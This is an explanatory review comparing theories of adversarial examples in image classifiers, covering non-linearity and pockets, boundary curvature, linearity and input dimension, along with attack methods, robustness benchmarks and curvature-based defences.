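# Subspace theories of adversarial examples, compared with linearity and dimensionality

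## Adversarial examples and what a theory of them must explain

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Most of the research concerns images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that the image network AlexNet had labelled correctly and altered them by amounts a viewer can hardly see, which made AlexNet label them as ostriches. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lipschitz Thinking* that Battista Biggio and colleagues independently found the same weakness in neural networks and in support vector machines, an older kind of classifier.

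More than a decade later, there are many attacks and some partial defences, but no agreed explanation. Some researchers attribute adversarial examples to the non-linearity of neural networks, others to their local linearity, and others to the number of coordinates in an image. In *Convolutional Neural Networks with Transformed Input based on Robust Tensor Network Decomposition*, Ong, Ng and Kuo (2018) argued that none of these explanations carries over from one kind of attack to the next. They proposed an alternative, here called the image-SVD theory, which traces adversarial examples to closely spaced singular values of the input image. Comparing these explanations requires a precise definition, a list of the facts to be explained, and a little linear algebra.

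### The definition, and what a budget permits

An image classifier receives an image x as a list of n numbers, the pixel values, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It returns a probability p(c | x) for every class c, and its answer is the class with the highest probability. Write c* for the correct class. In the form that Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) use in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, a perturbation δ makes x + δ an adversarial example if

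arg max p(c | x + δ) ≠ c*  and  ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The left-hand condition makes the answer wrong. The right-hand condition keeps the perturbation within a size limit ε, the budget.

Other authors write the left-hand condition differently. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three versions, which require the classifier's answer on the perturbed image to differ from its answer on the original ("prediction change"), from the true label of the perturbed image ("error region"), or from the true label of the original ("corrupted instance", the version above). A perfect classifier has no error region, so it has no adversarial examples under the second definition, though it may have many under the other two. For an accurate classifier and a perturbation too small to change what the picture shows, the three definitions nearly coincide, and the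 difference matters mainly for theorems.

The budget depends on a norm, a way of measuring the size of δ. The L2 norm is the perturbation's ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest single change. The two norms permit quite different perturbations. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, or 3,072 values. The usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change every value by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. Changing them all by the full 8 levels produces a perturbation of L2 length 1.74. The usual L2 budget is 0.5, less than a third of that length, but it puts no separate cap on any one value. The attacker can change every value by about 2.3 levels, or change a single colour value of one pixel by half its range.

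The same L-infinity budget allows a greater L2 length when the image is larger. ImageNet, the standard large benchmark with a thousand classes, typically gives a network 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The usual L-infinity budget for ImageNet is only 4/255, yet it allows an L2 length of 6.1. A value of ε therefore means little without the norm and the number of coordinates.

### The attacks

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss. The loss is the number that training tries to make small, and it is high when the network is wrong; the gradient is the direction in which a small change to the input raises it fastest. The attacks that matter for comparing the theories are these:

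- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every input value by ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss, in a single step.
- The basic iterative method (BIM) does the same in many small steps and trims the result back to the budget after each one, and projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same loop, usually started from a random point inside the budget.
- DeepFool pretends that the network is linear near the current image, steps to the nearest decision boundary (the surface on which the answer changes) under that pretence, and repeats until the class really does change.
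- The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) runs an optimiser that shrinks the perturbation and the correct class's lead at the same time.
- A universal perturbation is one fixed δ, computed from many images, that fools the network when added to most others.
- An adversarial patch replaces a small region of the image with whatever pixels work best and leaves the rest alone.
- Spatial deformation (stAdv) bends the image smoothly, so that pixels move instead of changing colour.

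FGSM, BIM and PGD try to maximize the loss within a fixed perturbation budget, while DeepFool and CW look for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. Patches and deformations fit the formal definition badly, because a patch is large in any norm at the pixels it covers, and a slight bend can greatly change the pixel values next to a sharp edge.

### How robust classifiers are in 2026

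Researchers usually measure robustness by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can search every perturbation, so researchers run strong attacks and count the images the model still classifies correctly. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this gives only an upper bound, since a better attack may exist. The standard test is AutoAttack, which *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) describes as a fixed set of four attacks: two automatic versions of PGD, one that looks for a nearby decision boundary, and the Square attack, which uses no gradients. The upper bound can be very loose. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports that when Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, ran it on 49 published defences, it lowered the reported robustness of all but one, and in eight cases by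 more than 30 percentage points.

Without a defence there is nothing to measure. An ordinary WideResNet, a common image network, gets 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images right and has a robust accuracy of 0%, as Salvatore and colleagues report. The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples generated during training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the best results from RobustBench, the leaderboard that uses AutoAttack:

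| Benchmark and budget | Best standard model, clean images | Most robust model, clean images | Most robust model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 99.50% | 93.60% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 99.50% | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 96.08% | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 91.00% | 78.80% | 62.12% |

On CIFAR-10, attacks within the L-infinity budget still make the most robust listed model misclassify about 18 images in every 100 that it would otherwise get right. Results are far worse on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and the same image size.

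The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the table would miss any later progress. All four leading models use a step from Amini and colleagues' *MeanSparse* (2024), added after training, that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. *MeanSparse* also reports a test of an attack designed to get around this step. The attack was more effective than ordinary PGD, and a significant gain in robustness remained, but the test used a much smaller network than the ones in the table. Brau and colleagues put the CIFAR-10 record slightly lower, at 74%, for a model trained on 300 million generated images. They also cite a projection that reaching the plateau of about 90% would take some 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, around a billion times the computation used for the 74% model.

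Robust accuracy also does not guarantee that a model categorizes images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated images designed to make pairs of robust classifiers disagree, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Seventeen other robust models, not used to make the images, agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between participants.

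### Four facts to explain

The direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 100 units each, on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Adversarial perturbations with an average size of 0.058 per pixel raised its error on the training images from 0% to 100%. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 raised the error to 5%. A theory of adversarial examples must therefore explain why harmful directions exist near almost every image and why random noise so rarely hits them.

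Adversarial examples also transfer, meaning that those made for one model often fool another. In the same experiment, Szegedy and colleagues tested each model on the examples made for the others. The clearest comparison is between the 100-unit network and a similar one with 200 units per layer, because neither made errors on the unperturbed training images, so the perturbation caused every error. Examples made for the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, and those made for the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Other error rates in their results overstate transfer. One heavily constrained linear classifier misclassified 21.1% of the 100-unit network's examples, but it had already misclassified 21.2% of the unperturbed images, so that figure is no evidence of transfer. Random noise of size 0.1 fooled neither of the two networks, and the team also found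 transfer between networks trained on separate halves of the data. An accident of one training run therefore cannot be the whole cause, but a theory that predicted complete transfer would also be wrong.

A theory must also explain universal perturbations. Ong and colleagues attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, on 1,000 images, and adding a single perturbation to every image cut its accuracy to 19.6%. An explanation that treats each image's vulnerability separately does not predict this. The causes of the network's vulnerability at different images must have something in common.

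Finally, very different attacks all succeed. Ong and colleagues ran nine attack settings on the same network and images. Accuracy fell to 25% under the single-step gradient attack, 17% under CW, 13.4% under DeepFool, about 1.5% under BIM and zero under the patch. Apart from the patch, the perturbations all had an L2 length about 8% of the image's. The sizes are similar partly because Ong and colleagues enlarged the DeepFool and CW perturbations after they had already succeeded. The results show that each attack succeeds at that size, but they are weak evidence about which is most efficient. The comparison omits spatial deformation, which needed a much larger change to succeed in their separate tests. The image-SVD theory's claim to apply more broadly than its rivals rests on this variety of attacks.

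### Gradients, Jacobians, subspaces and projections

Suppose a network computes a single score F(x). Its gradient g is a list of n numbers, one for each input value, giving the rate at which the score changes with that value. For a small enough perturbation δ, F(x + δ) is approximately F(x) + g·δ, where g·δ is the sum of the products of matching entries. If the L2 length of δ is fixed, the score rises most when δ points along g. If the L-infinity size is fixed at ε, the score rises most when every entry of δ has size ε and the same sign as the matching entry of g, which is the perturbation FGSM uses.

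Each output of a classifier has its own gradient with respect to the input. These gradients are the rows of the Jacobian J, the matrix of first derivatives, which has 10 rows and 3,072 columns for CIFAR-10. A small perturbation δ changes the outputs by approximately Jδ.

A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few chosen directions. Two directions in a 3,072-dimensional input space span a flat plane through the origin. The projection of a vector onto a subspace is the part of the vector that lies inside it, and the remainder is perpendicular to it. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole. The vector (3, 4) has squared length 25, and its projection onto the horizontal axis has squared length 9, so 36% of its squared length lies along that axis. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik,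 Callies and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of squared length inside a subspace to measure how closely a vector aligns with it.

The baseline for this share is a random vector, which in n dimensions has on average k/n of its squared length in any given k-dimensional subspace. For ten dimensions out of 3,072, that is about a third of one percent, so a perturbation with even 5% of its squared length in such a subspace is far from random.

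### Singular value decomposition on a small matrix

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix A as UΣVᵀ. The columns of U and V are perpendicular directions of length one, the left and right singular vectors, and Σ holds a strength for each matched pair, the singular values, in descending order. An equivalent way to put it is that SVD splits a matrix into a sum of very simple matrices, each the product of one column and one row. Take the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5):

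```
3  0       1.5  1.5        1.5  -1.5
4  5   =   4.5  4.5   +   -0.5   0.5
```

The singular values are √45 ≈ 6.71 for the left-hand piece and √5 ≈ 2.24 for the right-hand piece. In each piece the two rows are multiples of one another, so each piece has rank one. Dropping the weaker piece leaves a low-rank reconstruction that is off by at most 1.5 in any entry and keeps 90% (45/50) of the sum of squared entries. No other rank-one matrix comes closer by that measure. The same rule holds for matrices of any size, and *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) gives it as the reason for keeping an image's largest singular values when compressing it. Ong and colleagues rebuilt a photograph from its 10, 20, 30, 50 and 100 largest singular values. The strongest pieces carry the broad areas of light and dark, and the weaker ones add fine detail.

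The same factors also describe how the matrix stretches input vectors. In the example, the right singular vectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The matrix stretches an input of length one to length 6.71 along the first and 2.24 along the second. No input of length one comes out longer than 6.71, so the largest singular value is the worst-case gain. Brau and colleagues use it to bound how far a layer of a network can amplify a perturbation.

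### Three matrices, three questions

The meaning of the claim that adversarial perturbations lie in an "SVD subspace" depends on which matrix is decomposed. Papers mainly use three matrices. The sizes below are for CIFAR-10.

| Matrix | Size | A right singular vector is | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image, one colour channel | 32 × 32 | a pattern across the picture, 32 numbers | Which patterns make up this picture, and how easily does a small change disturb them? |
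| Gradients or perturbations from N images, one per row | N × 3,072 | a direction in input space | Do different images share the directions that fool the network? |
| The network's Jacobian at one image | 10 × 3,072 | a direction in input space | Which small changes to this image move the outputs most? |

The image-SVD theory is based on the image matrix. *A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (2018) also decomposes this matrix, and compares the singular values and vectors of a clean image with those of its adversarial version. The matrix does not depend on the network, so its singular values are the same whether the image is given to a robust classifier or a non-robust one.

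The stack of gradients does depend on the network. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) builds it as a matrix whose rows are the gradients at many images, each scaled to length one. The leading right singular vectors of this matrix are the directions that the gradients have most in common, and in earlier experiments, some of them worked as universal perturbations. The paper calls the matrix J, although it is not the Jacobian of a network at any one image.

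The Jacobian describes the network's behaviour near a single input. Some researchers instead decompose the weight matrix of one layer to see which directions that layer amplifies or suppresses. In this work, "the subspace" can refer to directions at either extreme. Studies of worst-case gain focus on the directions with the largest singular values, while Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues built an attack around those with the smallest, which the layer almost erases.

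Some variants fall outside this scheme. For instance, *Subspace Defense* (2024) stacks the internal features that a language model computes for many sentences and decomposes that matrix. The main risk is confusing the image matrix with the other two. A right singular vector of a CIFAR-10 image has only 32 entries, so it must be multiplied by the matching left singular vector to make a full picture before it can be added to the image as a perturbation. If the gradients of a thousand images share ten directions, we learn a good deal about the network but nothing about whether the singular values of any one photograph are close together.

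## Non-linearity: rare pockets and curved boundaries

The networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained classified new images almost perfectly, yet every image they tried had an adversarial example close by. To explain why ordinary test images rarely turn out to be adversarial, they suggested briefly, at the end of their paper, that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of extremely low probability. The pockets take up so little of the input space that a test image almost never lands in one, but they are scattered so densely, like the rational numbers, that nearly every image has one nearby. Szegedy and colleagues said they did not know how often pockets occur. They also described a network's output as a highly non-linear function of its input, and later researchers took non-linearity to be their explanation for adversarial examples.

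*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) turns the comparison with rational numbers into a classifier. The classifier sorts numbers into positive and negative, and gets every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. A number picked at random is irrational with probability one, so random testing will almost surely find no errors, but every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. A classifier can therefore be highly accurate and still have adversarial examples near every input. Tanay and Griffin objected that nobody had explained why training would produce such a strange rule.

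The comparison cannot be literally true either. A network's scores change continuously with its input, so if the wrong class scores highest at one point by some margin, it also scores highest throughout a small ball around that point. The pockets must therefore have some width, and the dispute is about how wide they are.

"Non-linearity" has come to cover two different claims. The pocket hypothesis says that the learned function is irregular at small scales, so that the answer flips back and forth over tiny distances. The curvature account says that decision boundaries are smooth but bend towards the images in certain directions. The pocket hypothesis is much less well supported, but evidence against it is not evidence against curvature.

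### Transfer between training sets

Some of the evidence against pockets comes from Szegedy and colleagues' own transfer experiments. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on each half. They also trained a third network, with hidden layers of 123 and 456 units, on the first half. Then they made adversarial versions of the test images for each network and tried them on the other two. The table gives the error rates for examples made for the 100-unit network trained on the first half.

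| Change to the test images | Differently shaped network, same half | Same design, other half |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, average size 0.062 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Same directions, enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise, size 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Random noise, size 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

All three networks got about 2% of the unaltered test images wrong, so adding noise barely changed their error rates. At their original size, the adversarial examples had only a modest effect on the network trained on other data, which got 5.9% of them wrong.

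Enlarging a perturbation moves the image further along the same straight line, here by more than half the original distance. If the adversarial example sat in a tiny pocket, the image should come out on the far side, and the original network should classify it correctly again. Instead, that network misclassified every enlarged example, and the other two made far more errors than before. This suggests that the image crosses a boundary into a large region of wrong answers, and that the other networks' boundaries are a little further out.

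### How wide are the pockets?

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, used random noise to measure the width of adversarial regions. For each of three classifiers, they made 125 adversarial images, added noise of various strengths, and checked 100 noisy copies at each strength. Only noise considerably stronger than the original perturbation moved images completely out of the adversarial region. The regions around the original images were even more stable. We would expect that difference under almost any theory, because an adversarial example made with the smallest possible change lies just over the boundary.

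However, a region could pass the noise test and still be very thin in one direction, because in a space with 150,000 dimensions a random vector has only about 1/390 of its length along any given direction. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tested the adversarial direction itself by moving an MNIST digit steadily along its FGSM direction. They found that the wrong answers filled long unbroken stretches of the line.

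In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many perpendicular directions fool a network on the same image. For a fully connected MNIST network they found 44 on average, of which 25 also fooled a second network. Random combinations of these directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. The L2 budget of 5 was generous to the attacker, at about three times the average distance to the boundary in the adversarial direction. With two convolutional networks, they found only 15 directions, of which 2 fooled both.

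Single-step attacks also test the pocket explanation. If pockets lay at arbitrary places, the gradient at the original image would not help to find them, and one step along it should mostly fail. Goodfellow and colleagues found that one FGSM step raised the error of a maxout network, a type built from linear pieces, to 89.4% on MNIST and that of a convolutional version to 87.15% on CIFAR-10. Their budgets were large (a quarter of the full pixel range on MNIST). *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) used a tighter budget of 4/255 and found that one step left an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 38% accuracy, while 20 steps of PGD left it with 0.2%. So the gradient at the original image is a good guide to where adversarial examples are, but it becomes less accurate as the attack moves away from that image, as it would on a curved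 surface.

Universal perturbations are even harder to reconcile with pockets. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed one perturbation for each of six ImageNet networks, changing no pixel value by more than 10 on a 0–255 scale. Depending on the network, the perturbation changed the predicted class of 77.8% to 93.7% of images not used to compute it. Random vectors of the same L2 length fooled one of these networks on only 10% of images. If pockets were scattered independently around each image, they would not all lie at the same offset from their images.

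Misclassified images also appear to be connected to the rest of the region for the class the network assigns them. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, took pairs of images that an ImageNet network put in the same class and looked for a path between them that stayed in that class. Their method tries a straight line, pushes the midpoint back into the class if the line leaves it, and repeats this on each half. It found a path for all 1,000 pairs, and for another 1,000 pairs in which one image showed something else and was in the class only because it had been perturbed. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 89% of the straight lines between correctly classified ships stay inside the "ship" region. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) extends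 the tests from paths to loops, checking whether a surface inside the region can fill each loop. These results suggest that the regions are not riddled with holes, but they do not measure width, since a path can run through a narrow corridor.

The pocket hypothesis is correct only about the low probability of adversarial examples. Natural images and random noise mostly miss the adversarial regions, even though those regions are large.

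### Curvature in two dimensions

A flat map can illustrate the effect of curvature. Suppose an image sits at its centre and the nearest point of the decision boundary is one unit north. If the boundary is a straight east-west line, moving the image one unit north changes the classifier's answer, but moving it due east never does.

If the boundary instead curves around the image, the correct region can be a disc of radius R whose edge still passes one unit north of the image. A step due east or west then leaves the disc after √(2R − 1) units, which is 3 units when R is 5 and about 1.7 when R is 2. The boundary's curvature is 1/R, which by convention is positive here because the boundary bends towards the image. A boundary that bends away has negative curvature, and a step due east never crosses it.

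The closest boundary point is one unit away in all these cases, so this kind of curvature leaves the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation unchanged. It adds directions in which a moderately small step also crosses the boundary, which matters if many images share such a direction.

### Universal perturbations from shared curvature

*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) uses curved boundaries to explain how a single perturbation can fool a classifier on many images. The direction to the nearest boundary point may differ from image to image, but if the boundary curves towards nearly all the images along one shared direction, a single step in that direction fools nearly all of them. Flat boundaries can produce a similar effect if the nearest boundary point lies in the same direction for many images. But when one flat boundary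 separates two balanced classes, a step that pushes one class across it pushes the other further away, so a single vector fools only half the images.

Their theorem scales distances so that each image is one unit from the boundary. It assumes a subspace of m dimensions in which, for almost every image, the boundary has positive curvature of at least κ along most directions. A universal perturbation then exists of length roughly 1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ, so stronger curvature means a smaller perturbation. The proof also gives a way to find one, since a random vector of that length from the subspace will probably work.

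The team tried the recipe on LeNet, a small CIFAR-10 network, using 100 training images to find the directions with the greatest average positive curvature. They then drew random combinations of these directions, scaled to a fifth of the length that random noise needs to fool the network on most images. These vectors fooled the network on nearly 85% of unseen images, about as many as their 2016 algorithm did using at least 2,000 images. Random combinations of directions perpendicular to the boundary, which ignore curvature, did worse. The 2016 algorithm doesn't use information about curvature either, but its universal perturbations pointed along directions in which the boundary was strongly curved. Along random directions, the boundary was nearly flat. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) also found that different images largely share these curved directions.

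A subspace of usable directions would explain why retraining helps so little. In the 2016 experiments, fine-tuning a network on universally perturbed images lowered the fooling rate of a newly computed perturbation from 93.7% to 76.2%, but after a second round the rate was 80.0%.

This is good evidence for universal perturbations, although the decisive test used a small, old network. It is weaker evidence for adversarial examples in general, because the theorem assumes that the boundary is close to each image, which a general theory has to explain. Fawzi and colleagues also measured how much of an ordinary adversarial perturbation lies in the 200 most curved shared directions. These directions contained about 41% of the perturbation's squared length for LeNet and 36% for a second network, compared with 6% for random noise. That is a strong concentration, but most of the perturbation still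 lies outside the curved subspace.

### Training against curvature

The loss can be curved too, and its curvature does bring adversarial examples closer. Suppose the loss must rise by 1 before the network makes a mistake, and its slope at the image is 1. If the loss rises in a straight line, the attacker needs a step of length 1. With a curvature (second derivative) of 4, a step of 1/2 is enough, and with a curvature of 12, a step of 1/3 is enough. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved bounds of this form in many dimensions, assuming that a quadratic function approximates the loss well near the image.

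Adversarial training makes the loss much less curved. The CURE method was developed to test whether this causes the robustness or is a by-product. It penalises curvature directly, using the difference between the gradient at an image and the gradient a short step away, without training on adversarial examples.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalised departures from a straight line instead. They defined γ as the largest gap, anywhere within the budget, between the true loss and its linear approximation ℓ(x) + δ·∇ℓ(x). For every permitted perturbation,

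|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ.

The first term on the right comes from the slope and the second from non-linearity. Their method, LLR, penalises both. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255. The two tests used different networks and attacks, so only figures from the same test are comparable.

| Test | Training | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
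| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 20-step PGD | Ordinary | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| | CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Qin and colleagues, stronger attack | CURE | 84.45% | 45.51% |
| | Adversarial | 85.27% | 49.79% |
| | LLR | 86.28% | 52.81% |

Defences of this period often only hid their gradients from the attacker, but CURE kept 44.5% accuracy under an attack that uses no gradients. Qin and colleagues' strongest attack reduced the published CURE model's accuracy to 37.57%. On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR reached 47.0%, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. At 16/255 it scored 6.1%, no better than the alternatives.

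Qin and colleagues also found something close to the irregular function that the pocket hypothesis describes. When they ran adversarial training with a weak attack of one or two PGD steps, the loss surface became jagged, with γ around 10, and robust accuracy was zero. With four or more steps, γ fell to around 0.1 and robust accuracy rose to about 46%. So networks can be very irregular at small scales, but in these experiments the irregularity was a side effect of training against too weak an attack. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) uses a similar linearity penalty to prevent this kind of failure.

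Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on networks being "too linear". Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded the opposite, because making the loss more linear makes networks more robust. The experiments rule out the simple version of the linear account, in which more linearity always means more vulnerability, but they don't isolate the effect of curvature. The loss is a curved function of the network's outputs, so even an exactly linear network has a curved loss, and the curvature generally increases as the outputs respond more strongly to the input. Penalising the loss's curvature therefore also discourages steep slopes. Qin and colleagues showed that, under some approximations, the slope term is at most √(2γ/p), where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. Explicitly penalising the slope as well raised robust accuracy from 49.38% to 51.13% on CIFAR-10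 and from 41.3% to 47.0% on ImageNet.

Vulnerability doesn't require curved boundaries either. Szegedy and colleagues tested a classifier with no hidden layers, whose boundaries are flat, and made it misclassify every training image with perturbations of average size 0.062, only slightly larger than those that fooled their 100-unit network. Flattening the loss also leaves many adversarial examples. After Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples, its accuracy at 4/255 was 56.9% under 20 steps of PGD and 61.0% under a single step. One step in a straight line therefore did almost as much damage as the longer attack.

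## Linearity: small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of single-step attacks as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. Their argument starts from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs, w·x, and extends to neural networks through three premises:

1. Near a given image, a network's output changes almost linearly, so a perturbation δ changes it by about w·δ, where w is now the gradient at that image.
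2. The FGSM perturbation, which changes every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, raises the output by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).
3. This sum grows with the number of inputs n, while the largest change to any one input stays at ε.

With enough inputs, changes too small to see should therefore add up to a large change in the output.

The formula for the rise is arithmetic, but the claim that networks are nearly linear is empirical. Goodfellow and colleagues supported it by pointing to how engineers design networks. ReLU units, whose output max(0, z) consists of two straight pieces, are popular because they are easy to train. Engineers also tune sigmoid units, which flatten out at both ends, to stay mostly in their nearly straight middle range. The growth of the sum depends on the unstated assumption that the weights do not shrink as inputs are added. For the attack to succeed, the score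 itself must also not grow as fast as the sum.

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. Suppose every weight is +0.1 or −0.1 and ε is 0.1. Each pixel can shift the score by 0.01, so if all the changes align with the weights, the total shift is 7.84. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is 0.01 × √784 = 0.28. The aligned perturbation is 28 times as effective as the random one, although both have the same L-infinity size and L2 length. The ratio is the square root of the number of pixels, so it is greater for larger images. This is a good explanation of why networks tolerate random noise much larger than the perturbations that fool them.

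A shift of 7.84 can change the answer only if the score is no larger than that. Suppose the pixel values are +0.5 or −0.5. If they have no relation to the signs of the weights, the score is typically about 0.05 × √784 = 1.4, and the attack easily overturns it. If every pixel matches the sign of its weight, the score is 0.05 × 784 = 39.2, and the attack removes only a fifth of it. Much of the dispute over the linear explanation is about which of these cases real classifiers resemble.

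### One step, and a model that is not linear

FGSM should work well on a neural network only if the network is close to linear over the distance of the step. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on several models:

| Classifier and data | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST 3s and 7s | 0.25 | 99% | – |
| Softmax with no hidden layer, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
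| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Radial basis function network, MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% on mistakes |

The logistic regression model got only 1.6% of the original digits wrong. The softmax classifier, which is linear apart from its final conversion of scores to probabilities, did worse on adversarial examples than the deep maxout network, so depth is not the cause of the vulnerability. Averaging twelve maxout networks did not remove it either. The ensemble's error rate was 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole ensemble and 87.9% when it targeted a single member.

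The radial basis function (RBF) network was the non-linear comparison. An RBF unit responds to inputs near a chosen centre and its response weakens with distance, whereas a linear unit's response keeps growing as the input moves in its direction. The RBF network's confidence was 60.6% on clean images and close to zero on the images that fooled it. On random noise, it never gave any class a probability above 50%, while the softmax classifier did so for 59.8% of the noise images and a maxout network for 98.35%.

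This supports the linear account, but less strongly than it seems to. The RBF network still misclassified more than half of the adversarial images. FGSM is also a weaker attack on a curved function than on a straight one, so the test favoured the RBF network. RBF networks generalise poorly, and when Goodfellow and colleagues made models with quadratic units resistant enough to adversarial examples, those models all had high error rates on their training images. The experiment shows that a less linear model can have low confidence in its mistakes, but not that such a model can also be accurate.

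Goodfellow and colleagues also offered a linear explanation of transfer. They suggested that networks trained on the same task resemble the linear classifier one would get from the same data, so the same directions cause errors in all of them. To test this, they made adversarial examples for a maxout network and gave them to a softmax classifier and an RBF network. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. This difference fits the explanation, because the softmax classifier is more linear than the RBF network. But 54.3% is still far above the 11% expected from choosing at random among the nine wrong digits. Either the RBF network is partly linear too, as Goodfellow and colleagues thought, or some digits are easier to confuse. They concluded that linear behaviour accounts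 for much of transfer, but not all of it.

### Does the score grow as fast as the attack?

Tanay and Griffin objected that adding inputs increases the score as well as the shift. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions, w·x also grows in proportion to n, so the ratio of the two stays constant. They tested this by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which gave 51 times as many inputs, and adding a little noise. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) at each size to tell 3s from 7s, and both had an error rate of 2.7%. Causing 99% of the digits to be misclassified required a perturbation of L2 length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. That is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the extra inputs did not make the classifier more vulnerable.

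The enlarged digits contain almost no new information, since interpolation computes each new pixel from its neighbours. The test shows that more inputs do not always mean more vulnerability, but it does not cover weights that match the images less well.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) worked out that case in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Engineers normally start training from random weights with a variance of 1/d, where d is the number of inputs to a neuron, so that the typical size of its output doesn't depend on d. A typical weight is then about 1/√d, and the aligned shift is ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d. The shift grows more slowly than Goodfellow and colleagues thought, but the score does not grow, so vulnerability still increases with √d. This argument depends only on the weights, whereas arguments from concentration of measure depend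 on how the data are spread out. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the result for most standard architectures before training. In experiments, the growth persisted after ordinary and adversarial training, but it weakened and eventually vanished as they strengthened a regularisation penalty on large gradients.

That makes the two sets of results compatible. A linear SVM's gradient is its weights, and regularisation penalises large weights. In the enlargement test, Tanay and Griffin used more regularisation than they needed for the best accuracy. The number of inputs matters when training lets the gradient grow, but has little effect under a penalty strong enough to keep the gradient small.

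Their next objection was that some linear classifiers have no adversarial examples. They made two classes of 100 × 100 images. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class separated them perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the boundary, and a person would also place that image halfway between the classes. This classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity and high dimension together are not sufficient to produce adversarial examples. The formula in the linear argument still gives the right answer here, since an ε of 0.1 shifts the score by only a fifth of its distance from the boundary, but it is a mistake to draw a conclusion from the shift without comparing it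 with the score.

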